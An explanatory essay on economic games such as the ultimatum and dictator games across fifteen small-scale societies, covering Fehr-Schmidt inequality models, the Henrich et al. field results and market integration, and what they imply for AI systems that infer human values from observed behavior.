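# What economic games across cultures imply for learning human values from behavior

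## How economic games work and how values are inferred from choices

An economic game is an experiment in which people make choices that decide how much real money they and others receive. Experimental economists developed these games in the 1970s and 1980s, mostly with university students, to test how closely real bargaining and cooperation matched economic theory. In the mid-1990s, anthropologists began running the same games in small-scale societies, which are communities of foragers, herders or small farmers who deal mostly with people they know. How much players shared and how much unfairness they tolerated varied far more between these societies than between groups of students in different countries.

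Those differences bear on artificial intelligence (AI) research that aims to have machines infer what people value from what they do. Experimenters with economic games have been trying a small version of this for decades. They watch someone make a choice about money and infer what that person cares about. The games are simple enough for anyone to check the inference by hand, and enough people have played them in enough places to show where it fails.

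### Four games

In the standard form of each game, players do not learn who their partners are, play once, and take home what they earn. The sum they divide is called the stake. In *Introduction, Project History, and Guide to the Volume*, Ensminger and Henrich describe fieldwork in which the stake was about one day's local wage. They argue that real money on that scale holds people's attention and discourages the empty talk that hypothetical questions invite.

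In the dictator game, one player, the dictator, divides the stake between herself and a second player who has no say. A dictator who wanted only to maximize her own money would give nothing, but many people give something. In *Social Preferences*, a review of three decades of this research, Fehr and Charness (2024) report that the average gift is typically around 20 percent of the stake.

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers part of a stake to a responder, who accepts or rejects the offer. If the proposer offers 30 out of 100 and the responder accepts, they leave with 70 and 30. If the responder rejects, both leave with nothing. A money-maximizing responder accepts any positive offer, so a money-maximizing proposer who expects this offers 1. However, *'Economic Man' in Cross-cultural Perspective* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2005) reports that students' most common offer is half, their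 average offer is between 40 and 45 percent, and responders reject an offer of 20 percent about half the time. Raising the stake to as much as three months' income changes these results little. Some field teams ask the responder to state in advance whether she would accept each possible offer, and then hold her to her answer. This lets them learn the lowest offer she will accept, as well as her response to the offer she received.

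The third-party punishment game adds a bystander to the dictator game. *Costly Punishment Across Human Societies* (Henrich, McElreath and colleagues, 2006) gives an example with a $100 stake. The dictator keeps $90 and gives $10 to a second player, while a bystander with $50 of her own watches. The bystander may spend $10 to make the dictator lose $30. If she does, the dictator ends up with $60 instead of $90, and she ends up with $40 instead of $50. The second player gets $10 either way, so the bystander's spending only reduces the dictator's payoff. A money-maximizing bystander never pays, and a money-maximizing dictator who knows this gives nothing. Yet in early experiments reported in *Third-party punishment and social norms* (Fehr and Fischbacher, 2004), almost two-thirds of the bystanders paid to punish unfair splits.

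Researchers use the public goods game to study cooperation in groups. *Towards a Biopsychological Understanding of Costly Punishment*, which reports an experiment at a German university, uses a common set of numbers. Four players hold 20 units each and decide how many to put into a shared pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool by 1.6 and divides it equally among the four, regardless of who contributed. If everyone puts in all 20, everyone ends with 32. If one player puts in nothing and the others put in everything, that player ends with 44 and the others with 24 each. Each unit in the pool returns only 0.4 to the person who contributed it, so a money maximizer contributes nothing, whatever the others do. Four money maximizers would end with 20 each instead of 32. Students who play once contribute about half on average, and most of them put in either everything or nothing. When the same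 group plays repeatedly, contributions fall towards zero.

### From choices to preferences

Economists infer what people want from what they choose, a method called revealed preference. Someone who takes tea when she could have had coffee at the same price prefers tea, at least on that occasion. The inference requires consistent choices. If she picks tea over coffee, coffee over juice, and juice over tea, no ranking fits. If her choices are consistent, an economist can summarize them with a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome so that she always picks the available outcome with the highest number.

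The numbers that represent a person's choices need not track her own money. But Fehr and Schmidt (1999) noted in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* that almost all economic models assumed people pursue only their material self-interest, and they proposed an alternative. Under that assumption, a responder who refuses an offer of 20 has made an error. Many economists instead kept the idea of consistent choice and expanded the list of things people care about to include social preferences, meaning a willingness to give up money to change what other people receive. People may give up money to raise someone else's income, as a dictator does by giving, or to lower it, as a responder does by rejecting an offer.

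Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, tested whether unselfish choices could come from a consistent ranking of outcomes. In a modified dictator game, the choices of over 98 percent of subjects fit such a ranking. This is strong evidence that people give consistently, but weak evidence about why they give. A player who resents a village rule to hand over a third of any windfall, but obeys it, would pass the same test.

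The best-known utility function with a social preference in it is the one that Fehr and Schmidt proposed. For two players it reads:

U = x − α·max(y − x, 0) − β·max(x − y, 0)

Here x is the player's own money and y is the other player's. She loses α for every unit by which she has less than the other player, and β for every unit by which she has more. If α and β are both zero, she cares only about her own money. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that being behind hurts at least as much as being ahead, so α is never smaller than β. They also kept β between 0 and 1. They found a β of 1 implausible because a player with that value would throw away a dollar just to shrink her lead. They believed that some people enjoy being ahead, which would make β negative, but left them out because they make almost no difference to the outcomes of these games.

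If a responder accepts an offer of 20 out of 100, she gets 20 and the proposer gets 80. Her utility is then 20 − 60α, where 60 is how far she is behind and α is how much she minds being behind. If she rejects, both get nothing and her utility is 0. She therefore rejects when 60α is more than 20, that is, when α exceeds 1/3. More generally, she rejects any offer below a share α/(1 + 2α) of the stake. This cut-off is a quarter when α is 0.5 and a third when α is 1, and it stays below half however large α is.

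A dictator who has 100 and keeps everything is ahead by 100, so her utility is 100 − 100β. An even split leaves no gap and gives her a utility of 50, so she prefers it to keeping everything when β exceeds 1/2. Each unit she gives reduces her payoff by 1 and narrows the gap by 2, so giving raises her utility when 2β is greater than 1. This holds for every unit up to the even split. The formula therefore predicts that a dictator will give either nothing or half, unless β is exactly 1/2.

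In a 1994 experiment that Fehr and Schmidt cite, about 60 percent of dictators gave something, but less than half. Fehr and Schmidt conceded that such data clearly refute the prediction, and suggested replacing the model's straight line with a curve. If each further unit of advantage bothers a dictator more than the one before, she will give until the remaining gap no longer bothers her enough to give more, and that point can lie at 30. This is a reasonable repair, but it makes an economist's conclusions about a dictator's motives depend partly on which curve the economist picked.

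The formula does better at explaining why the same people can look fair in one game and ruthless in another. In a market version of the ultimatum game, nine proposers make offers to a single responder, who can accept only the highest. In all four countries where researchers ran this game, competition drove the winning offer up to all or nearly all of the stake within five or six rounds. Fehr and Schmidt proved that this outcome follows for any values of α and β, because no proposer can prevent inequality by holding back, so each does better to outbid the rest. This is a problem for inferring values from behavior, since players who care deeply about fairness produce the same result as players who do not care at all. In this game α and β are therefore not identifiable, meaning that the data could not, even in principle, single out one explanation among those that fit.

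Nunnari and Pozzi (2022), in *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*, pooled 289 estimates from 40 articles and found averages of 0.467 for α and 0.331 for β. Under the formula, a person with these values would refuse ultimatum offers below about 24 percent and would keep everything as a dictator. The estimates vary a great deal, though, partly with the task. Estimates of α were higher, and those of β lower, in games where players had to consider each other's moves than in tasks where one person decided alone. Different people took part in different studies, so this does not prove that one person's α changes from game to game, but it does make it hard to treat 0.467 as a constant of human nature.

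### Five explanations of one gift

Suppose a farmer plays the dictator game with a stake of 100 and gives 30 to an unseen person from her own village. The researcher records the 30, but at least five different things could have led the farmer to give that amount.

The farmer's choice could express a value, which is something a person cares about that guides her choices in many situations and that she would stand by on reflection. Perhaps the farmer cares that other people in the village have enough. If so, she also helps at harvest and lends tools when nobody will hear of it, and she would not want to care less after thinking it over.

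Or the farmer may be following a norm, a shared rule about what one should do in a given kind of situation, upheld by the expectations of others. People in her village might expect anyone who comes into money to give about a third of it to somebody else, and she might follow the custom even if she finds it tiresome. Krupka and Weber (2013), in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, measured such rules separately from behavior by paying people to match other people's ratings of how appropriate each possible choice was. Together with a liking for money, the ratings predicted how giving changed from one variant of the dictator game to another, which most theories of social preferences could not do. This suggests that what looks like a taste for equality is partly a sense of what is appropriate in the situation. It also explains why a game's frame, the way it is named or described,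 matters, since the frame suggests to players what kind of situation they are in. The line between a norm and a value is not sharp, because people can come to hold a shared rule as their own, but the test is whether the farmer would keep giving if others stopped expecting it.

People may also give because of what they believe about others. The farmer may suspect that the researcher will think less of her if she keeps everything, or that the neighbors will find out. Ensminger and Henrich report a test of the first suspicion, using a version of the game in which not even the researcher could learn what a player had given. Orma and Samburu herders in Kenya were just as generous in this version, but the change affected adults in rural Missouri significantly more. So the same level of giving can depend partly on a belief about being watched in one place and hardly at all in another.

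In the ultimatum game, a proposer's beliefs about what responders will accept can fully explain a generous offer. To match earlier experiments, Fehr and Schmidt assumed that 30 percent of responders accept anything, 30 percent require at least a quarter of the stake, 30 percent a third, and 10 percent four-ninths. An entirely selfish proposer who knows this and offers 1 out of 100 earns about 30 on average, because three in ten responders accept. If he offers a quarter, six in ten accept and he earns 45. His best choice is to offer a third, which nine in ten accept, earning him 60. An onlooker who saw only that offer could mistake it for concern for the responder.

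A constraint limits what a person can do, whatever she would like to do. The farmer may need 70 for medicine that evening, in which case she is giving away all she can spare and her 30 understates her generosity. In *Preferences and constraints*, Pisor, Gervais and colleagues (2020) count the loosening of constraints among the main merits of economic games. In daily life people may have nothing to spare, or may have to share with anyone who asks, so observers learn mostly about their circumstances. In a private dictator game, the researcher provides the money and nobody asks the player for it. This loosens the constraints but doesn't remove them, because players may still have debts to pay and relatives to feed, so a gift of 30 means something different from a poor household than from a rich one.

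Finally, the farmer may have misunderstood the game. If she thinks the recipient can refuse, as in the ultimatum game, her gift is a bargaining offer. The public goods game is much easier to misunderstand than the dictator game. *Is intuition really cooperative?* reports an online experiment in which only 43.3 percent of players who read short instructions understood the conflict between their own interest and the group's. Longer instructions with numerical examples lowered the figure to 31.8 percent.

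Researchers disagree about how much this matters. One team found misunderstanding in no more than 4 percent of its players and concluded that confusion could not explain cooperation. Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, replied that in one of that team's experiments, 74 percent of the players passed a quiz on the rules but then answered incorrectly when asked whether the contribution that earns a player the most in a given round depends on what the others contribute. It does not, because contributing zero always earns the most. *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games* goes further and attributes most of the apparent altruism in these games to confused players who are trying to make money. That conclusion would be too strong for economic games in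 general, since someone who turns down 20 in an ultimatum game and goes home with nothing is unlikely to have misunderstood that accepting would earn more. In public goods games, however, an observer who takes every contribution as a sign of concern for the group will often be wrong.

All five can influence the same gift, and researchers can't separate them using the number 30 alone. They change one thing and check whether the gift changes. If people give less when their choice is hidden, beliefs about onlookers were part of the cause. If people give less after hearing the rules again, misunderstanding was part of the cause. If the gift changes when the game is described differently, players were probably asking themselves which rule applied.

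### Learning values by observation

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the closest AI counterpart to revealed preference. IRL methods observe behavior and compute a reward function that would explain it, where a reward function assigns each situation or outcome a number for how much an agent wants it. Ordinary reinforcement learning goes from a reward function to behavior, and IRL does the reverse, as *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) explains. Estimating α and β from a person's choices is a small-scale version of the same exercise. IRL is attractive for AI because nobody has to write human values down in advance. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) describe a robot whose only task is to serve a person's reward function, which it does not know at the start and has to learn. *Occam's razor is insufficient to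 infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) presents inference from behavior as one way to solve the value alignment problem of getting AI systems to act in line with human values. Such methods usually assume that people choose optimally apart from random noise, and even then more than one reward function fits the same behavior.

A machine of this kind learns a person's values only if three conditions hold. The first is that what it infers is actually a value. If the farmer gave 30 because of a custom she dislikes, a machine that keeps giving away a third of her income on her behalf has learned something true about her village but is doing her a disservice.

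The value also has to persist. People change their minds for good reasons, and a machine could track slow change by continuing to observe them. But if the same farmer gives 30 in one season and 5 in the next, and nothing in her life explains the difference, a machine could not use either amount to learn what she values.

An estimate of someone's values also has to carry over to new situations, since the point of learning them is to act well where the person has not already shown what they want. Economists call part of this problem external validity, which is how well behavior in an experiment predicts behavior outside it. Fehr and Schmidt suggested an easier test within the laboratory, which is to estimate a person's α and β from one game and see whether they predict what the same person does in the others. Pisor and colleagues caution against expecting too much even of a well-designed game,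 because behavior in one setting may not generalize to another. A person may treat others one way in the market and another way in church, and an anonymous game with a stranger's money might resemble either setting or neither.

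## The ultimatum game in fifteen small-scale societies

Until the mid-1990s, people seemed to play the ultimatum game similarly wherever economists ran it. *Does Culture Matter in Economic Behavior?* (Henrich 2000) lists average offers of 44 or 45 percent from Pittsburgh, Tokyo, Tucson and Yogyakarta in Indonesia. Players in Jerusalem offered less, 36 percent on average, but their most common offer was still half. Boyd and Henrich noted in *Cross-cultural Ultimatum Game Research Group*, their proposal for a wider study, that many economists had come to regard such bargaining as the product of innate reasoning that all humans share. But nearly all the evidence came from university students.

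### The Machiguenga

In 1996 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich ran the game among the Machiguenga, who garden, hunt and fish in the Peruvian Amazon. Each Machiguenga family produces almost everything it needs, and families rarely cooperate with one another. Henrich worked in Camisea, a village with about 70 adults, and set the stake at 20 soles, or 2.3 days' pay from the logging and oil companies that sometimes hire there. He explained the game to a first group in Spanish, had a bilingual teacher explain it again in Machiguenga, and then went through it a third time with each player alone. Players had to answer at least two practice questions correctly before they could play. Henrich excluded several people who still could not do so after half an hour or more.

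The 21 proposers offered 26 percent on average, and their most common offer was 15 percent. Ten of them offered 20 percent or less. Responders refused only one offer, which was among those ten. Several told Henrich that they would take any money, however much the proposer kept. They seemed to think it was bad luck to be the responder and did not feel cheated.

Henrich then repeated the experiment in Los Angeles to check whether his procedure had caused the low offers. He recruited 15 pairs of graduate students from UCLA's anthropology department, which had about as many members as Camisea had adults. He used the same instructions and practice questions, and the stake was $160, again about 2.3 days' pay. As in Camisea, the participants knew him and might have to deal with him again. The students offered 48 percent on average, and nobody refused.

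In his interviews, the few Machiguenga who offered half said that half was fair, and that others in the village would certainly have accepted less. All of them had had unusually close contact with Westerners, especially missionaries. In Los Angeles, some proposers also offered half "to be fair", but others said they had considered offering less and gave half in case the other player refused a lower offer. The offers alone would not show these different reasons.

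### The joint project

One odd result from one village could have had many causes. In November 1997 a research network of the MacArthur Foundation brought together twelve experienced field researchers and several behavioral economists, who redesigned the laboratory games for remote places and for players who could not read. The field researchers then ran the ultimatum game with 564 pairs of players in fifteen small-scale societies across twelve countries. They also ran public goods games in six of the societies and dictator games in three. Players were anonymous to one another and played once, for stakes of one to ten days' local wages. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues first reported the results in *In Search of Homo Economicus* (2001), and the figures below come from the fuller 2005 paper by Henrich and colleagues.

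| Society | Country | Main livelihood | Pairs | Average offer (%) | Offers refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamalera | Indonesia | Whaling and trade | 19 | 57 | 4 of 20 (invented offers) |
| Aché | Paraguay | Gardening and foraging | 51 | 48 | 0 of 51 |
| Shona | Zimbabwe | Farming | 117 | 44 | 9 of 118 |
| Orma | Kenya | Herding | 56 | 44 | 2 of 56 |
| Au | Papua New Guinea | Foraging and gardening | 30 | 43 | 8 of 30 |
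| Achuar | Ecuador | Gardening | 14 | 43 | 2 of 15 |
| Sangu | Tanzania | Farming and herding | 40 | 41 | 6 of 40 |
| Gnau | Papua New Guinea | Foraging and gardening | 25 | 38 | 10 of 25 |
| Tsimane' | Bolivia | Gardening | 70 | 37 | 0 of 70 |
| Kazakhs | Mongolia | Herding | 10 | 36 | 0 of 10 |
| Torguuds | Mongolia | Herding | 10 | 35 | 1 of 10 |
| Mapuche | Chile | Farming | 31 | 34 | 2 of 31 |
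| Hadza | Tanzania | Foraging | 55 | 33 | 13 of 55 |
| Machiguenga | Peru | Gardening | 21 | 26 | 1 of 21 |
| Quichua | Ecuador | Gardening | 15 | 25 | 0 of 14 |

Average offers ranged from 25 to 57 percent, compared with 40 to 50 percent in industrial societies, and the most common offer ranged from 15 to 50 percent. Proposers did not generally offer the smallest possible amount in any of the societies. Some of the samples are small, and the refusal counts are especially uncertain. In Ecuador, where the researcher randomly paired Achuar and Quichua players with one another, the 2001 report lists two refusals for the Quichua and none for the Achuar, while the 2005 paper lists two for the Achuar and none for the Quichua.

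Responders varied at least as much as proposers. The Tsimane' accepted every offer, although nearly half were for 30 percent or less. The Aché also accepted every offer, but they received very few low ones, so there is little evidence of how they feel about them. The Hadza rejected 9 of the 21 offers of 20 percent or less. In about half of the societies, responders behaved roughly as money maximizers would, which students generally do not.

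Many Au and Gnau proposers offered more than half, and responders refused these offers about as often as low ones. Students almost never behave this way. Henrich and colleagues trace the pattern to local customs of gift-giving, in which accepting a large gift creates a debt that the receiver must repay when and how the giver chooses. Fehr and Schmidt's inequality formula cannot explain these refusals. Someone who gets 60 while the proposer gets 40 is ahead by 20. Even if she minds being ahead as much as the formula allows, accepting is worth 60 − 20 = 40 to her and refusing is worth 0, so no values of α and β within the formula's limits make her refuse. A researcher who fitted the formula to Au and Gnau choices would have to treat these refusals as mistakes.

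The other two games also produced patterns that student experiments had not. Average contributions to the public good ranged from 22 percent of the endowment among the Machiguenga to 65 percent among the Aché. The Orma, who likened the game to their own village collections, gave 58 percent. The Tsimane' average of 54 percent was similar to that of student groups. But students who play once tend to contribute everything or nothing, while only 5 percent of Tsimane' players contributed nothing and 1.5 percent contributed everything. Among the six societies that played both games, those that offered more in the ultimatum game also tended to contribute more to the public good, with a correlation of 0.79. This could mean that a group's generosity carries over from one game to another, but six data points are weak evidence.

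In the dictator games, the Orma gave 31 percent on average, the Tsimane' 32 percent and the Hadza 20 percent. Giving nothing is the most common choice among students, but few or no players in these three groups did so.

Once Henrich and colleagues accounted for a proposer's group, the proposer's sex, age, schooling and relative wealth did not predict the offer. There were a few local exceptions, such as among the Tsimane', where men offered somewhat more than women and people with more schooling offered somewhat less. Wealth predicted offers within a group in only one of the twelve data sets where the researchers tested for this. Group membership accounted for about 12 percent of the variance in individual offers, so most of the variation was between members of the same group. The group averages were easier to explain, since they rose with market integration and with how much people gain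 from working with others outside the family.

### Were the offers selfish?

To separate generous offers from offers made out of fear of refusal, Henrich and colleagues calculated the "income-maximizing offer", which is what a proposer would offer if she cared only about money and knew exactly how responders in her group behaved.

The researchers used the responders' decisions to estimate p(s), the chance that a responder would accept a share s of the stake. The income-maximizing offer is the s that maximizes the proposer's expected earnings, (1 − s)·p(s).

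We can do a rough version of the calculation for the Machiguenga. Responders accepted nine of the ten offers of 20 percent or less and all eleven larger offers. If all the low offers were equally likely to be accepted, a proposer who offered 15 out of 100 could expect to earn 0.9 × 85 = 76.5. One who offered 25 could expect 75, so the two most popular offers in the village paid about equally well. But this result depends on a single responder. If that person had accepted, the expected earnings from offering 15 would have been 85, and if one more responder had refused, they would have been 68.

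The team knew that a few refusals could move the result this much, so they simulated rerunning the experiment 1,000 times by drawing offers and responses at random from their data, and recalculated the average offer and the income-maximizing offer each time. Henrich and colleagues report that the average offer exceeded the income-maximizing offer in every rerun among the Achuar, Orma, Shona and Sangu herders, and in more than 98 percent of reruns among the Machiguenga and Mapuche. It was higher in about 75 percent of reruns for the Hadza and about 41 percent for the Sangu farmers, so these two groups may simply have been making as much money as they could.

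The test does not work for the remaining societies. The Aché, Tsimane', Kazakhs and Quichua refused no offers, so there is no estimate of how low a proposer could have gone, though responders would probably have accepted much less. Among the Au, Gnau and Torguuds, refusals were not systematically related to offer size. In Lamalera, responders were answering offers the researcher had made up.

That leaves six groups whose proposers clearly gave away more than they needed to. An economist would first suggest that they were avoiding risk. Suppose that responders always accept 40 out of 100 and accept 10 two-thirds of the time. Offering 40 leaves the proposer with a certain 60, while offering 10 leaves her with 90 two-thirds of the time, which is also 60 on average. A proposer who dislikes risk would choose the certain 60 even if she were not generous.

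Henrich and colleagues tested this by assuming that an amount of money x is worth x^ρ to a player. When ρ is 1, she cares only about the average payoff, and the further ρ falls below 1, the more she dislikes risk. For each group, they found the ρ that would make the average offer the best choice. The Shona's ρ was the least extreme, at about 0.13, but even that is hard to believe. It implies that a proposer dividing $10 would be indifferent between a 50% chance of keeping $9 and a guaranteed 4 cents. A well-known estimate of ρ from laboratory gambles is 0.81, which would make the same gamble worth about $3.80 to her.

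The researchers also measured attitudes to risk directly among the Mapuche and the Sangu by offering them choices between gambles. Both groups liked risk, and a person's taste for risk did not predict their offer. The estimates of ρ from the ultimatum game are imprecise because there were few refusals, and in some groups an ordinary value would fit the data nearly as well. But together with the gamble results, they make dislike of risk an unlikely explanation of the offers.

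Proposers had to guess the odds of refusal, which the analysis so far assumes they knew. People who face unknown odds tend to be careful, so the team asked how pessimistic proposers would have to be for their offers to make sense as attempts to earn money. They treated each of the 1,000 reruns as a belief that a proposer might hold about responders, and picked out the belief that called for the highest offer.

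| Group | Average offer (%) | Best offer for the most pessimistic money maximizer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Machiguenga | 26 | 25 |
| Mapuche | 33.5 | 33 |
| Orma | 43 | 40 |
| Shona | 44 | 40 |
| Sangu herders | 41 | 33 |
| Achuar | 42 | 30 |

Henrich and colleagues conclude that pessimism about refusals, combined with a dislike of unknown odds, can explain the gap. Proposers behaved as if they had guessed the highest offer that anyone might refuse, treated its refusal as certain, and offered slightly more. This explanation fits the offers very closely for the Machiguenga and Mapuche, and fairly closely for the Orma and Shona. It fits poorly for the Sangu herders and the Achuar, who offered 8 and 12 points more, respectively, than even the most pessimistic money maximizer would. The exercise also assumes that typical proposers held the most extreme of a thousand possible beliefs. It shows only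 that caution could have produced most of these offers.

### Generosity or caution

An offer by itself reveals little about a proposer's motives. About two-thirds of Shona proposers offered half, but a proposer whose β in the Fehr and Schmidt formula is above 1/2 would do so even if she were sure that responders would accept less.

If a proposer who cares only about money offers half and the responder accepts, she keeps 50. An offer of 40 would leave her with 60 if accepted, so she does better to offer half if she believes that more than one responder in six would refuse 40. An offer of 20 would leave her with 80 if accepted, so half is the better offer if she believes that more than three in eight would refuse 20. Someone who has never played before could reasonably hold both beliefs, and they would lead her to make the same offer as the generous proposer.

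A machine that uses IRL would face the same problem. If it assumed that proposers know the true rate of refusal, it would attribute the gap between actual and income-maximizing offers to generosity. If it assumed that they are pessimistic about refusals, it could attribute the gap to self-interest instead. The offers alone don't show which assumption is right.

More experience would not necessarily settle the matter. In a commentary published with the paper by Henrich and colleagues, the economist Ken Binmore points out that any division of the stake can be an equilibrium of the ultimatum game, a state in which neither player could earn more by changing only her own behavior. If responders in a village refuse anything under 40, selfish proposers offer 40. Once everyone offers 40, responders lose nothing by remaining ready to refuse less, because no one offers less. An even split, or a very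 uneven one, can persist in the same way. So a village could have a long-standing custom of generous offers even if everyone in it cared only about money.

The project's interviews can help explain why people made the offers they did. *Overview and Synthesis* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2004) reports that Mapuche proposers seldom mentioned fairness and that most said they were afraid of refusal. Even those who offered more than half said they were worried about the rare spiteful person who would turn down an equal split. The Machiguenga who offered half said the opposite. People's accounts of their own motives are not always reliable, but here they at least suggest differences in motive that the amounts offered don't reveal.

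The dictator game is a better check, because the recipient cannot refuse, but researchers ran it in only three of the fifteen societies. The Tsimane' gave 86 percent as much in the dictator game as in the ultimatum game, the Orma 70 percent and the Hadza about 60 percent. The drop was smallest among the Tsimane', whose proposers had little reason to fear refusal, and largest among the Hadza, whose proposers faced many refusals. Fear of refusal seems to explain a modest part of what proposers offered in these three societies, though a larger part among the Hadza. The rest could come from a norm of sharing or from worry about onlookers.

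In Conambo, Ecuador, Achuar and Quichua people live side by side and often marry one another. In the experiment there, proposers from both groups faced the same random mix of responders, but the Achuar offered 43 percent and the Quichua 25 percent. The actual risk of refusal was the same for both groups, so it cannot explain the difference. They may have held different beliefs about that risk or different ideas of what one ought to offer.

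### Differences in procedure

The 2001 report said that the experiments followed identical protocols in every group, but the 2005 paper lists eight ways they differed. In some places the instructions said that the money belonged to the pair, and in others that it belonged to the proposer. Some researchers gathered everyone in one spot, while others went from house to house, sometimes over several weeks. Some paid people for turning up. In Paraguay the researchers explained the game by comparing it to the way the Aché divide the fat of a hunted animal, and in Ecuador the researcher invited players to a *minga*, the local term for a communal work party. In Lamalera the stake was packs of cigarettes, because cash would have looked like gambling. Researchers in Lamalera, Mongolia and Paraguay showed some responders invented low offers to see whether they would refuse them, a deception the team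 later gave up.

In nearly every society, the players had known the experimenter before the game, often for years, but they did not always understand what this outsider was doing. Henrich and colleagues describe a pilot study in Mongolia in which some people thought accepting an offer meant taking the experimenter's own money, and others did not believe they would be paid. The researcher corrected these misunderstandings with repeated instruction and testing before collecting the results in the table. The team also checked whether offers varied with how long the researcher had spent in the field, and found no consistent pattern.

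Henrich and colleagues give three reasons for thinking that the fifteen societies themselves differed, not only the experiments run in them.

The researchers first say that offers and refusals do not correspond to the variations in procedure. This is somewhat reassuring, but with fifteen societies and eight kinds of variation, most combinations of procedures occur only once or twice, so a moderate effect could easily go unnoticed.

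The team also argues that such variations in procedure matter little where researchers have tested them. Among students, describing the proposer as a seller who names a price moves the average offer by only about a tenth of the stake, whereas taking the Machiguenga protocol to Los Angeles raised offers by 85 percent. Comparing these effects is useful, but most of the tests were on students, and the project's main point was that students are a poor guide to everyone else. The team concedes in a note that a change in procedure might matter a lot in one place and not at all in another.

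Their third reply is much stronger. When the same researcher used the same protocol in different places, large differences remained. Henrich got average offers of 26 percent from the Machiguenga, 34 percent from the Mapuche and 48 percent from students at UCLA. The researcher in Ecuador found a gap of 18 points within one community. The public goods game gives similar results. Under one protocol, the Machiguenga contributed 22 percent and students in Michigan 43 percent. Under another, the Mapuche contributed 34 percent and their non-Mapuche neighbors 58 percent. Differences in procedure cannot have caused these gaps. The same words from the same visitor may still have meant different things to a Machiguenga gardener and a graduate student, but that would also be a cultural difference, which an observer of their choices would have to understand.

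These comparisons do not show why the groups differ. In another commentary on the paper by Henrich and colleagues, Terence Burnham and Robert Kurzban object that researchers cannot assign people to cultures at random, so claims about what causes the differences remain doubtful.

The low offers in the table are fairly secure, because the comparisons include the Machiguenga, Mapuche and Quichua. The top of the range is much less secure. Lamalera is the only society with an average offer above 50 percent, and it also had the most unusual procedure, with cigarettes instead of cash and a stake worth ten days' wages. Without it, the highest average is the 48 percent of the Aché, whose instructions compared the game to sharing meat, and the range of averages shrinks from 32 points to 23. In the 2004 overview, Henrich and colleagues say they do not know whether the whalers would have been as generous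 with money. Their doubt is reasonable, because people can follow different rules for different goods. The Aché, for example, share meat and honey scrupulously but do not do the same with things they have bought.

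## Market integration as an explanation of the differences

The first project's researchers suspected from the start that a group's offers would reflect how its members make a living. Higher offers were associated with two features of local life, market integration (how far a household or community lives by buying and selling) and payoffs to cooperation (the gains from working with others outside the family). Together the two accounted for 47 percent of the variance in average ultimatum offers. A second round of experiments, published in 2010, measured market integration more carefully and again found that people in more market-integrated places gave more.

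What the link between market integration and generous offers reveals about values depends on its cause. If trading with strangers teaches people to care about strangers, then generous offers in market towns reflect what people there value. But trading may only teach them a rule for handling cash with someone they don't know. In that case, low offers elsewhere may mean that the players had no such rule, and would be weak evidence of how much those players care about other people.

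### Ranking the fifteen societies

The first project had no common measure of market integration, so the field researchers ranked their societies against one another. Henrich and colleagues explain that the researchers discussed at length what market integration meant and then stood in a line. Each compared the society she had studied with those studied by her two neighbors, and they swapped places until nobody needed to move. The Hadza ranked low because their lives would change little if markets disappeared. The Orma ranked higher because they often trade livestock and work for wages. The researchers ranked payoffs to cooperation in the same way. The Machiguenga and Tsimane', whose families do almost everything alone, ranked among the lowest, and the whalers of Lamalera, who hunt in large crews, ranked highest.

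The team admits that these rankings are subjective. The researchers made them before analyzing the data, but they had run the games themselves and presumably knew roughly how their own group had played. An outside expert who had not seen the results independently ranked the societies on one measure, social complexity, which here means how much decision-making happens above the level of the household. The expert's ranking correlated at 0.9 with Henrich's.

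A bigger problem is that market integration went together with almost everything else that distinguishes large societies from small ones. Its correlation was 0.93 with anonymity, meaning how often people deal with strangers, 0.91 with social complexity, and 0.73 with the size of settlements. With only fifteen societies, no statistical method could tell these features apart. The team therefore averaged the ranks for market integration, social complexity and settlement size into one index, which they called aggregate market integration. Payoffs to cooperation had almost no correlation with market integration (0.04), so the team could estimate its effect separately. Their equation for a group's average offer, in percent of the stake, was:

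offer = 26.1 + 2.1 × (payoffs to cooperation) + 1.2 × (aggregate market integration)

Scores ranged from 1 to 7 for payoffs to cooperation and from 1.25 to 10 for the market index. Lamalera scored 7 and 9, so the equation predicts an offer of about 52 percent. The actual offer was 57 percent. The Quichua scored 1 and 2, which gives a prediction of about 31 percent, but they offered 25 percent. The Orma and the Kazakhs both scored 2 and 9.25, so the equation predicts about 41 percent for each. The Orma offered 44 percent and the Kazakhs 36 percent.

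The 47 percent refers to differences between group averages. Most of the variation was between members of the same group, so the two rankings account for only about 6 percent of the differences between individual proposers. They would be little help in predicting what a particular person will offer.

In general, the individuals who traded most did not give most, although one might expect them to if markets make people generous. People who had worked for wages offered no more than others in six of the societies, and the Orma were the only clear exception. Machiguenga who grew more crops for sale offered somewhat more, though the evidence was weak, and there was no such pattern among the Au or Gnau. Living closer to a market did not predict offers among the Tsimane', Au or Gnau either.

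Market integration may affect people's behavior through their group's norms rather than through their own trading. A Machiguenga farmer who sells part of his crop may still follow the norms of his neighbors, who don't expect him to share with strangers. This is plausible, but it makes the market explanation harder to test, because researchers then have to compare whole groups, and they had only fifteen.

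### Purchased calories in fifteen populations

*Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment* (Henrich, Ensminger and colleagues, 2010) reports the second round, with 2,148 people from fifteen populations, ten of them new. The populations ranged from the Hadza, who bought none of their food, to two groups who bought all of theirs, workers in Accra, Ghana, and residents of rural Missouri. Most groups played the dictator game, the ultimatum game and the third-party punishment game.

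The team also addressed most of the differences in procedure that had caused problems in the first project. Researchers used the same scripts at every site, and translators checked the translations by putting them back into English. The stake was one day's local wage everywhere, and each player also received a fifth of that for showing up. The researchers chose adults at random, taught each player alone, tested their understanding, and deceived nobody.

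In the supplement to the paper, Henrich and colleagues describe another problem they had learned to guard against, which is that players may be told what to offer. In some separate experiments, young activists had organized whole villages and told everyone to offer half in the ultimatum game, and nearly everyone did. The researchers noticed because players no longer hesitated before announcing their offers, and they threw the data out. Someone who saw only the offers might have concluded that the villagers were exceptionally fair-minded.

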